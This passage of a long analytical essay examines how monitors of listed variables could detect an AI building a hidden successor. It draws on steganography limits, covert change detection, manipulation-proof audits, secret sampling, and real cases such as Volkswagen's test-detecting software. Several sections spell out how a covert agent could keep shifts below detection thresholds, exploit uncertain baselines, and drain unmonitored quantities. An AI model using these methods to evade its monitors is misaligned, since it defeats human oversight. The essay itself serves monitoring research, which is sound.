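At one reading a day, this would take 246 years. At one an hour, it would take just over ten years if the readings were independent, but most quantities change too slowly for that.

The next table shows how well the best test can do with fewer or more readings, assuming the readings follow a normal distribution and the monitor knows the size of the shift to look for.

| Independent readings | Shift in standard errors | False-alarm rate plus miss rate |
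|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 90,000 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 250,000 | 5 | 0.01 |

Evidence accumulates slowly because relative entropy depends on the square of the shift. A shift of δ standard deviations gives a relative entropy of δ²/2 per reading, or nδ²/2 over n independent readings. An agent that halves the shift therefore quadruples the number of readings the monitor needs.

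The monitor needs far fewer readings if the agent leaves a residue in many quantities. If 100 independent quantities each shift by 0.01 and the monitor knows in which directions, it can combine them, and 900 readings of each are enough. If it doesn't know the directions, it can check whether the averages are more scattered than chance would explain. This takes about 4,200 readings of each, still well below 90,000. Both figures depend on the quantities being independent.

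### The square-root law

Now suppose the hider can choose how much to hide. Ker considers a picture made of n independent black or white pixels. A hidden message of size m affects about m of them, making them black slightly more or less often. The message changes the expected number of black pixels in proportion to m, while the number varies by chance in proportion to √n. If m grows faster than √n, the warden can detect the message just by counting black pixels, with accuracy that approaches 100% as the picture grows. If m grows more slowly than √n, every possible detector becomes barely better than guessing.

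This is the square-root law of steganographic capacity. A picture with a hundred times as many pixels can safely hold a message only ten times as large, so the fraction of pixels that can be safely altered shrinks towards zero as the picture grows. With a perfect match, the amount the hider can conceal instead grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the law from independent pixels to data in which each element depends on the one before, provided that the hider's changes are independent of each other. Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for radio, where the sender hides a weak signal in the warden's background noise. In n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit on the order of √n bits while keeping α + β close to 1. If the sender tries to transmit faster than that, either the warden will detect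 the signal or it will be too faint for the receiver to decode.

If an agent cancels its effects imperfectly, the corresponding limit is on the shift that remains. To avoid detection by a monitor that will eventually have n readings, the agent has to keep the average shift to around 1/√n standard deviations. A shift that is undetectable after a month of monitoring may be detectable after ten years, so keeping old records has some value even if nobody finds anything in them at the time.

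### Monitoring with no fixed end

A real monitor usually has to decide continually whether to raise the alarm, without knowing when interference might begin. One standard method, CuSum, keeps a running score that rises when readings look shifted and falls when they look ordinary. It raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. The threshold determines γ, the average time between false alarms.

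*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies an adversary that knows γ, the average time between false alarms, and picks the size of its shift accordingly. For a fixed shift, the time to detection grows only with the logarithm of γ. By the paper's formulas, making false alarms a hundred times rarer, from one per 10,000 time units to one per million, raises the time to detect a shift of 0.1 only from about 600 units to about 1,500.

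An adversary that can choose a smaller shift does better. The figures below also follow from their formulas, for a monitor that raises one false alarm per million time units. A time unit is how long the ordinary noise takes to build up a standard deviation of 1.

| Shift per time unit | Average time to alarm | Total shift by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 61,000 | 605 |
| 0.003 | 256,000 | 767 |
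| 0.001 | 564,000 | 564 |
| 0.0001 | 937,000 | 94 |

With the smallest shift, the alarm comes at almost the same time as a false alarm would have, so it is weak evidence of a shift, but the total shift is also small. The total is largest for a shift of intermediate size, and Ramtin and colleagues showed that it cannot grow faster than √γ. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) found the same limit for separate readings that follow a normal or an exponential distribution in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*.

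This version is closer to the successor problem than the radio version, because it has no message or receiver. It also lets the monitor adjust its false alarm rate. Accepting false alarms a hundred times as often cuts the largest total shift to a tenth, so a monitor that can investigate alarms with little effort should set a low threshold.

### What if the monitor doesn't know the baseline?

These limits all assume that the monitor knows how the readings would behave without interference. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) describes an earlier finding that the square-root law can fail if the warden is unsure how noisy its receiver is. The sender can then transmit at a steady rate, because the warden might mistake the extra power for ordinary noise. According to the paper, this analysis assumed the noise level that was worst for the warden, and the results change significantly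 when one accounts for how likely each level is.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, proved the square-root law for a broad class of channels, provided that silence doesn't look like a mixture of the signals. If it does, a sender can mix signals in the right proportions to match silence exactly. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) explains that this can happen when the warden doesn't know the channel. The warden then has to average over several possible kinds of silence, and a sender may be able to imitate the average.

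This is a serious difficulty for anyone monitoring an AI, because the baseline is a world in which the AI stayed off, which nobody will ever observe. The monitor has to estimate it, perhaps from older records. If the monitor has 50,000 independent readings from before the AI was switched on, the baseline average has a standard error of about 0.0045, so the three-standard-error threshold is at least 0.013. A shift of 0.01 will never reach that threshold, however many readings the monitor collects after that. Detecting it would take more than 90,000 old readings from a period in which the quantity was not drifting for other reasons, and few economic statistics have such records.

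Armstrong's scheme avoids part of this problem by having the AI estimate both sets of probabilities itself. But that helps only if the AI estimates them honestly and accurately, and an outside monitor cannot check its estimates against a world that didn't happen.

### How a successor differs from a message

A hidden message is useful only if its receiver can find and read it. In Bash and colleagues' radio proof, the sender and receiver share a secret codebook, and the warden knows everything else about their system. Ker reports that the secret key must grow at least in proportion to the message, or an accurate detector exists. A warden could therefore defend itself by keeping the sender and receiver from sharing secrets beforehand.

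This defence does not work against a successor that acts alone, because such a successor has nobody to signal to. It needs no key, and it doesn't matter whether anyone could decode the residue it leaves.

The square-root law limits how many bits a sender can hide, but a successor also has a different goal, which is to change quantities that are not on the list. The residue limits this hidden change only to the extent that the successor makes errors, so the law constrains skilful successors much less than clumsy ones. With the same residue, a helper with an error of 0.01 per cent could hide a change a hundred times as large as the earlier helper could with its 1 per cent error in a coefficient. A helper with no error could hide a change of any size.

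A successor, however, has to control physical events, which is often harder than altering a few pixels. *Covertly Controlling a Linear System* (Amihood and Cohen, 2022) studies a system in which each value is a constant *a* times the previous value, plus a random shock, minus the controller's input. An observer sees every value exactly and knows how the system should behave.

If a is greater than 1, the system is unstable, and they proved that nobody can stabilise it secretly. With a = 1.1, for example, the effect of one shock grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. If the values stay small for that long, the observer can be confident that someone is controlling the system, because the values would otherwise have grown. A monitor should therefore be suspicious of some quantities that move too little, as well as those that move too much.

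A stable system is easier to control secretly. Amihood and Cohen showed that a controller that sees the exact values can change how strongly a system with normally distributed noise depends on its past, without the observer noticing. But a simple controller that sees only whether each value is positive or negative cannot stay hidden, even in a stable system. A covert controller therefore has to trade off how much information it uses, how well it controls the system and how well it hides. This gives defenders another reason to check what information a possible helper can access.

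These results apply to one quantity governed by a simple rule, so we can conclude little about economies directly from them. They also concern a controller that changes the system's natural behaviour, whereas a successor that cancels only its own effects would let the natural fluctuations continue. In an unstable system, it would also have to let the instability continue.

### Undetectable by whom, and from which data?

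Hidden signals can also arise without anyone intending them. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler examined an image-translation network that turned aerial photographs into street maps and then back into photographs. Training rewarded the network for reconstructing the original photograph. Its reconstructions included details that were not visible in the maps, because it had learned to store them there as a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The half of the network that rebuilt the photographs could read this pattern because training had in effect given both halves a shared key.

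Armstrong and Levinstein, by contrast, suggest treating undetectability as a sign of safety. They imagine someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. If we can't tell from all the evidence available today whether this person existed, they argue, the person must have had very little impact. Similarly, an AI would count as low-impact if nobody could tell from the later state of the world whether it had been switched on.

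These two views are compatible because they assume different data. The warden learns nothing from a letter whose message is perfectly hidden, but anyone who checks the cells after the escape will find them empty. Armstrong and Levinstein's detector could check the cells. It is an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, and it sees everything in a slice of the future, such as the state of the world fifty years later. It would easily detect a successor that had taken over every government while leaving a list of stock prices unchanged.

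They expected such a detector to be too sensitive, since it might always find some trace of even a harmless AI. So they proposed giving it a growing random sample of the data and recording the proportion, ρ, at which it could first tell the difference. They set the threshold, somewhat arbitrarily, at an expected likelihood ratio of 10, meaning that the sampled data are on average ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. An AI that had rebuilt the world would leave traces everywhere, so a tiny sample would be enough to detect it.

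For a shift of 0.01 standard deviations in normally distributed readings, the expected ratio after n readings is e^(0.0001n), which passes 10 at about 23,000 readings. If the slice contained a million such readings, ρ would be 0.023. With a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the expected ratio would pass 10 at about 230 readings, so ρ would be 0.00023.

The printed formula is backwards. It sets the penalty R equal to ρ, so the AI with the fainter effect would receive a penalty a hundred times as large. Setting R to 1 − ρ would give the intended order.

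The answer still depends on the choice of data. If the data include the AI itself, relative entropy is infinite, as Armstrong and Levinstein note. Coarse-graining was meant to solve this problem. An AI could match a short list of data exactly, which would make relative entropy zero. A large random sample of the whole world is much harder to match than a list the AI knows in advance. Random and secret checks are appealing for the same reason.

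But a random sample gives every piece of data the same weight, however important it is. Suppose the only evidence of a disastrous change were ten records among a billion. A 1 per cent sample would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. Over fifty years most disasters would leave far more evidence than this, but an AI that was going to cause one later might not.

Rewarding undetectability also gives the AI a reason to imitate whatever would have happened without it. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss having a chatbot or a person in the box answer if the AI stays off, so that an answer alone doesn't reveal that the AI is on. They recognise that the AI would then be motivated to imitate the substitute perfectly and do nothing more. To get useful work from it, they suggest comparing only worlds in which the answer turned out well. For example, the AI might recommend one of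 a thousand stocks, and if it stayed off, a stock would be chosen at random. The penalty would depend on the difference between the world in which the AI picked the best stock and the world in which the random choice happened to pick it. The AI could then raise the chance of a good pick from one in a thousand to near certainty without being penalised for that, but it would still be penalised for any other trace it left.

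## What can an audit of a fixed list of variables guarantee?

An audit of a fixed list can at best guarantee that the variables on the list have acceptable values. If people also value something missing from the list, an agent may gain by sacrificing it, possibly without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem of this kind for agents that maximise an incomplete score.

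In one model, the world has L attributes, and people are better off with more of each. The designers can include only some of the attributes in the agent's score, which the agent raises as far as it can. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond a certain point the agent can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The designers score the system only on revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. The starting values below are invented, with a floor of zero for each attribute.

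| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent does some good at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. It then keeps raising them until nothing remains of the other two attributes, and the users end up worse off than when it started.

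The loss in this example stops at zero, but the theorem covers cases where it does not stop. The theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of true value u, the set of possible worlds worth at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u. Second, the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Under these conditions, an agent that fully optimises any incomplete score will eventually push the true value below u, whatever method it uses.

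Suppose two attributes, x and y, can sum to at most 0. Both have diminishing returns, with x worth 1 − e^(−x) and y worth 1 − e^(−y). The agent's score counts only x. Starting from x = y = 0, an agent that moves to x = 3 and y = −3 lowers the total value to about −18. At x = 10 and y = −10, the total is about −22,000. A floor of −3 on y would have limited the loss to about 18.

If total value were instead just the sum of the attributes, the agent could trade y for an equal amount of x forever without changing the total. The first condition rules out this case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns or rising costs are typically enough to satisfy that condition, and most things people value seem to have one or the other.

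### Does holding the listed variables still help?

An impact penalty keeps the listed variables constant instead of maximising them, and in this model that helps only if the list is complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that any gain in the agent's score is a gain in true value if the agent keeps *every* unscored attribute constant and the score values the scored attributes correctly. But they thought it would be difficult to make an agent do this for a large and unknown set of attributes.

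If the agent holds only some of the unscored attributes constant, the theorem still applies to the rest, because fixing part of the world leaves a smaller problem of the same form. The agent can still raise its score by reducing the remaining unscored attributes. Even if the list contains a billion variables and omits only one valued attribute, the agent may achieve its entire gain by reducing that attribute.

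Armstrong's scheme has a partial defence because he capped the agent's goal. The theorem assumes that more of a scored attribute always raises the score, so it does not cover an agent whose score stops rising at a thousand paperclips.

Designers could also correct the score as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can work if the agent changes the world slowly and wastes no resources, and if people keep updating the score to include the attributes that matter most at that moment. If the agent also holds everything outside the score constant, people can reach the best possible state. In their model, however, people see the whole state of the world before each update. An audit limited to the list would not show which missing attribute had become urgent.

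### An opponent who knows the list

The agent in this theorem is careless but isn't trying to deceive anyone. It reduces diversity because diversity uses up attention, and it would do so even if someone were measuring diversity. A monitor that happened to add the right variable would therefore detect the decline. But a successor that knows the list and wants to stay hidden would protect the new variable too.

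Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. In the regressional form, choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. If true quality and error are independent, average zero and vary equally, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true quality of only 2. In the extremal form, the agent pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the causal form, the person using the measure breaks the relationship by intervening. These three forms don't need an opponent, but in the adversarial form, another agent with different goals causes the failure.

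They give a simple model in which the opponent never tampers with the measurement. The regulator uses a metric equal to the regulator's true goal plus an irrelevant feature X. The opponent sees this metric and then selects cases by its own goal multiplied by X.

Suppose a regulator licenses the factories with the highest safety scores, and fresh paint raises a factory's score without making it safer. A supplier wants the licences to go to factories that use its machines, so it puts forward painted factories that use them and an equal number of unpainted factories that don't. The pool looks balanced because half the factories in it use the supplier's machines. But if all the factories are equally safe, the regulator will choose the painted ones, which all use the supplier's machines.

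Carelessly optimising a poor measure may do little harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. If such gaps are rare enough, pushing the measure too far is merely useless, but if they are more common, it can be harmful. This is less reassuring when there is an opponent, who can deliberately search for a rare gap.

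Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds failures that arise between several agents, including spoofed or filtered inputs and the direct hacking of another agent's goal. We may learn little about these failures from experiments on careless optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how quickly an imperfect score stops tracking a better one as a model optimises it. The paper describes its results as unlikely to capture adversarial effects, because the models of that time were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and says its laws might break down once models could.

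### What do the auditor's answers leave open?

Research on auditing companies' algorithms assumes an opponent from the start. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a regulator that wants to know whether a lender's model treats two groups equally. The regulator cannot look inside the model but can submit applications and see which the model approves. It measures demographic parity, the difference between the groups' approval rates.

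After the audit, the lender may switch to another model, provided that the new model gives the same answers to the questions the regulator asked. Otherwise, the regulator could catch the lender by asking them again. The version space is the set of all models that the lender might use and that agree with every answer so far:

V(h, S) = { h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S }

Here h is the lender's original model, S is the set of questions, and H is the set of models available to the lender. An audit is ε-manipulation-proof if its estimate is within ε of the true figure for *every* model in the version space. The estimate then stays this accurate whichever of these models the lender switches to.

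An ordinary random sample does not guarantee this. Suppose one group has 200 applicants, and the lender always rejects applicants from the other group. The regulator checks 100 of the 200 at random and finds 30 approvals, so it estimates the gap at 30 per cent. This is probably close to the truth on the day of the audit. But the lender can then move the gap anywhere from 15 per cent, by rejecting all of the other 100, to 65 per cent, by approving them all, without changing any decision the regulator checked.

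A manipulation-proof audit can require far more checks than a simple estimate. About two dozen random checks are enough to estimate an approval rate to within 25 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence, however many applicants there are. If the lender can change each decision separately, a manipulation-proof audit with the same margin has to check half the applicants, or 500,000 out of a million.

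A manipulation-proof audit needs far fewer questions if the lender has less freedom. Suppose the lender gives each of 1,000 applicants a credit score and must approve everyone above some cut-off. The regulator can ask about the middle applicant, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten questions locate the cut-off, which determines all 1,000 decisions. Yan and Zhang found an optimal way of choosing questions for any finite set of models. They also proved, under a standard assumption about computation, that even approximating the number of questions this method needs is intractable in general, so they designed a more practical one.

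The same idea applies to monitoring an AI, with the worlds the agent could bring about replacing the models the lender could use. An agent with few ways to affect the world is like the lender with a cut-off, and an agent that could set each quantity separately is like a lender that could change each decision.

### Models that can fit anything

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that no clever choice of questions helps if the company's models can produce any pattern of answers. Let a and b be the proportions of the two groups that the auditor checks. The width of the range of gaps that remain possible is then exactly

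2 − (a + b)

Before the audit, the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. Checking a tenth of each group reduces the width only to 1.8. To know the gap to within ±0.05, the auditor would have to check 95 per cent of both groups. It doesn't matter which members the auditor picks, because it learns nothing about one answer from another.

Few models can produce any pattern, but many large ones can memorise a set of arbitrary answers and still perform well on everything else. Godinot and colleagues extended their analysis to these models and concluded that an auditor cannot do better than random sampling here either. Without lying, the company could train its model to give the desired answers to the audit questions and pursue whatever it wanted on other questions.

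The experiments covered four kinds of model (linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees) on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes, with 500 settings in all. The auditor checked a random tenth of each dataset. A model's capacity was measured by how well it could fit random labels. As capacity rose, the range of gaps consistent with the audit widened, and came close to the maximum of 2 on the student and income data. The effect was weaker on the defendant data, where none of the models had much capacity.

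The models that performed best on new data were mostly easy to audit, which helps auditors of honest companies. But a company trying to evade the audit could choose the hardest model to audit within the same family, and in most cases this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A monitor therefore can't assume that evasion will make a model much less accurate.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room for manipulation remains after an audit of limited size. Let N be the number of people whose decisions a company would reverse to make its model as unfair as possible, B the number of decisions the auditor can check, and s_max the size of the larger group. If the company can change any unchecked decision, it can increase the gap by at least

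(N − B) / s_max

as long as B is less than N. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000. The company approves 600 people in one and 500 in the other, so the gap is 0.1. To make it as large as possible, the company would approve the remaining 400 in the first group and reject the 500 in the second, which makes N = 900. An auditor who can check 300 decisions, and chooses them as well as possible, still leaves room for the gap to rise by 0.6, to 0.7. A random 300 would include only about 135 of the 900, leaving room for a rise of about 0.77.

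Requiring the checked decisions to be representative of the whole also weakens the audit, because the auditor can no longer concentrate on the decisions the company would most like to change. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, companies gained less than the formula predicts, because they can't freely choose which decisions a real model reverses. Larger audits reduced the gain but did not eliminate it.

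These results concern companies that answer truthfully and change their models later. If a company can tell which questions come from the auditor, it can give the auditor different answers than it gives everyone else.

### Keeping the questions secret

An auditor might try to catch such lies by comparing the company's answers with those it would expect from an honest model. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this fails if the company knows what the auditor expects. The auditor considers one set of models plausibly honest and another set fair. At least one model must belong to both sets, or the auditor could condemn the company without an audit. The company can find such a model and answer as that model would. An auditor that uses a dataset of known answers therefore has to keep it private.

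*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the company doesn't learn which of its answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on a long list of candidate questions. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers with a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing them later. The auditor then looks up a random sample of the answers using private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor doesn't see the rest of the answers. A lookup in a one-gibibyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

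A company that knows which people the audit will sample needs to falsify very few answers. If the audit covers 400 people split equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. When the sample is secret, the company has to change answers throughout the candidate list, because it can't tell which changes will affect the result. It also has to reduce the gap by more than the rules require, in case the auditor draws an unfavourable sample.

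Even with a secret sample, an auditor needs a way to detect lies, so it includes canaries, which are questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. Godinot and colleagues modelled a company that tried to hide half of its model's unfairness and failed to recognise 80 per cent of the canaries. On data about race and criminal defendants, the company would have to change 39 answers if it knew the sample and 156 if it didn't. Keeping the sample secret therefore raised the auditor's chance of catching a lie with 50 canaries from 68 to 90 per cent. On a hate-speech dataset in which one group was very small and the gap between groups was tiny, the chance stayed below 3 per cent.

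The increase from 39 to 156 has two causes. The candidate list was twice as long as the sample, which doubled the number of lies but not the proportion of answers that were lies. The rest came from the safety margin, since the calculation is for a cautious company that removes the whole gap instead of half of it. A company that removed only half would change about 78 answers. It would be no more likely to hit a canary than before, but it would fail the audit about half the time. The theorem also gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, so a company willing to take risks might make fewer.

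### How many secret checks are enough?

Suppose an agent has disturbed 1 per cent of a long list of candidate quantities, and a monitor secretly checks 300 of them at random. The monitor has a probability of about 0.95 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one disturbed quantity. If the agent had known which 300 the monitor would check, it could have left those unchanged and avoided detection.

| Proportion disturbed | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
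|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 1 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 29,956 |

The number of random checks an auditor needs hardly depends on the length of the list, as long as the list is much longer than the sample. According to *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), detecting a problem that affects a proportion ε of cases, with a probability of failure of at most δ, takes on the order of (1/ε) × log(1/δ) random checks. If 300 such checks find nothing, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the agent has disturbed less than 1 per cent of the variables on the list.

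This confidence requires each check to be reliable. If a check of a disturbed quantity detects the disturbance only one time in ten, the monitor needs about 3,000 checks instead of 300. Checks are less reliable when disturbances are very small or the baseline is uncertain.

Keeping the list secret mainly makes more work for the agent. Suppose the monitor checks 300 of 10,000 candidate quantities. An agent that has the list needs to keep only those 300 unchanged. For a 50 per cent chance of avoiding detection without the list, it can change only about 23 of the 10,000. An agent that can keep each quantity unchanged with probability 0.999 has the same 74 per cent chance of passing all 300 checks in both cases, but without the list it has to do this for all 10,000 quantities.

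This extra work might deter a successor in the physical world more than it would deter a software company. The company can change another thousand answers in a database with almost no effort, but the successor could need factories, workers and energy to keep another thousand real quantities on course, and these might themselves disturb something. The deterrent is weaker if the quantities share a few causes.

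A monitor doesn't need to hide every quantity on its list. If people value clean water, an agent that keeps the water clean because it expects an inspection is doing what they want, as long as the inspection measures the actual water. Secrecy is most useful for the miscellaneous quantities that Armstrong hoped would expose an attempt to gain power, such as circus ticket prices, because nobody benefits much from an agent holding those constant.

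### What lies outside the candidate list?

Checking a secret sample of the candidate variables can never reveal more than reading all of them. Suppose two worlds agree on all N candidates but differ in something else. Any sample of the candidates gives the same readings in both worlds, so no method of choosing the sample can distinguish the two. Keeping a sample of k secret means the agent must preserve all N candidates instead of only k, but it can still change anything else.

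Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that give the same answer to every possible question must also match on that property. If a property isn't testable, no number of questions can determine it. A takeover that leaves every listed variable unchanged is not testable in this sense. Adding candidate variables helps only if the hidden change affects them, which is again the problem of sensor placement.

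Godinot and colleagues recognise this limit in their own method. The company knows the candidate list, so it can still adjust its answers across the whole list. A good result on an unrepresentative list may also mean little for the company's other customers. They suggest that an auditor could instead send encrypted questions, which the company would answer without being able to read. The auditor could then ask about any possible customer without an agreed list, but this currently takes far more computation and often requires changes to the model.

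An auditor might also demand more than a model's decisions. Yadav and colleagues studied a case in which the auditor wants to know whether a linear model uses a particular feature, such as an applicant's postcode. A single question is enough if the company truthfully supplies the closest application that would have received the opposite decision, because the difference between the two applications shows which features the model uses. For an AI that builds successors, the equivalent might be access to its designs and plans, though undecidability results limit what anyone can prove about an arbitrary program.

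A monitor cannot encrypt its queries to the world. It can read only what it has some means of measuring, and an agent that knows those means can work out what they would miss. If the agent also needs resources to keep all the candidate variables unchanged, the theorem on omitted attributes suggests that it would draw them from quantities outside the list, since those are the only ones it can deplete without being caught.

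## What have firms done when they knew what would be measured?

Firms that knew what an inspector would measure have often kept the reading acceptable during the inspection and changed little else. Three well-documented cases involve Volkswagen's diesel cars, air pollution in American counties and the accounts of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. In each case, a measurement outside the original monitoring scheme exposed the difference between the inspected readings and what happened at other times.

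### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to certify that the model meets emissions limits. The carmaker submits results from standard tests, in which the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds. One limit covers nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and can worsen asthma. The law forbids devices that weaken emission controls in normal driving, but the standard tests did not measure emissions under those conditions.

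The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test diesel vehicles on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three vehicles and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and another emitted 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

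The two worst vehicles also took the standard test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state regulator. They emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, well below the limit of about 0.043. The road tests should have been easier in one respect, because the engines were already warm and cold engines normally emit more. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, one of the two vehicles averaged six times the limit, although it met the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

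These results showed a gap but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three vehicles. A university news release, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), later identified the two worst vehicles as Volkswagens.

The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, software in about 482,000 cars turned the full emission controls on only during official tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. According to the announcement, a university's tests had raised questions about the cars' emissions. Volkswagen admitted that month that it had used the software, after the regulators demanded an explanation.

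The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the final total at about 590,000 vehicles, including some with larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion penalty.

According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Department of Justice, supervisors in engine development realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet stricter American emissions limits and attract enough customers. They also knew that regulators would use standard tests with published driving patterns. Their subordinates therefore designed software to recognise those tests.

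Other manufacturers' diesels also tended to emit more on the road than in the laboratory. A 2017 ICCT press release reported that light-duty diesel vehicles certified in the laboratory emitted, on average, 2.3 times the NOx limits in real driving. We can't tell from this average how much of the excess was deliberate. But with an average that high, someone who found a car emitting twice its limit on the road would have had little reason to suspect that car in particular. Volkswagen's gap stood out because it was much larger.

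### Air pollution one day in six

The gap in American air pollution is far smaller, but the evidence for it comes from many more places. The EPA limits particulate matter, the tiny particles found in smoke and dust, and judges whole counties by the readings at their monitoring sites. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. The agency therefore lets many sites sample every sixth day, and it publishes the calendar before the year begins, so anyone can look up which days won't be sampled at those sites.

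*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, and its instruments estimate the quantity of particles in the air from how much sunlight they block. In the areas around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, estimated pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. It stayed roughly level for the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth.

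It is hard to think of an innocent cause with a six-day cycle, since neither the weather nor the working week has one. Zou also looked for the dip in places where nobody had a reason to produce it. He found none around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same calendar, but had no legal limit to enforce. Around 490 sites that sampled one day in six and later closed, the gap was about 2.1 per cent before closure and disappeared afterwards, even though the calendar continued.

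After the sites closed, pollution rose on the days when they would have taken samples but changed little on other days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to unmonitored ones. The evidence that overall pollution rose is weaker. Zou estimated a rise of 0.87 per cent, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because only one day in six had changed.

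The average hides a lot of variation. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's average in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. When recent pollution was far below the limit, there was no gap. Suppose the monitored days in a county average 14.8 micrograms and the other five days are 7 per cent dirtier. The true average is then about 15.7, so the county appears to be under the limit when it is over it. With a gap of 1.6 per cent, the true average would be almost exactly 15.0. (This assumes that pollution at ground level follows the satellite's estimates, which cover the whole column of air.)

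Factories probably did not organise this by themselves, because they rarely have last month's readings and a county may contain many factories. Zou suspected that local governments helped to coordinate it. When local agencies expect bad air, they issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that agencies were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings, and it doesn't prove that officials also asked factories to cut back, but it does show that some of the people responsible for compliance were paying attention to the monitoring schedule.

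Firms' ability to respond also mattered. Large gaps were more common in counties with many manufacturers of wood products, which run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can choose when to produce. Power stations emit more particles, but many run around the clock and would find it expensive to stop for a day. The American Economic Association's summary of Zou's map places the largest gaps in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest.

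A local agency that runs its own monitors can also switch them off at convenient times. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Lehman Brothers at the end of the quarter

Lehman Brothers published its accounts four times a year. By late 2007, investors and rating agencies were paying close attention to its net leverage, which is roughly a bank's assets, after certain exclusions, divided by its own capital. A small fall in the value of its assets can ruin a bank with high leverage. Lehman wanted to lower the ratio by selling property investments and loans, but it could not sell many of them without large losses.

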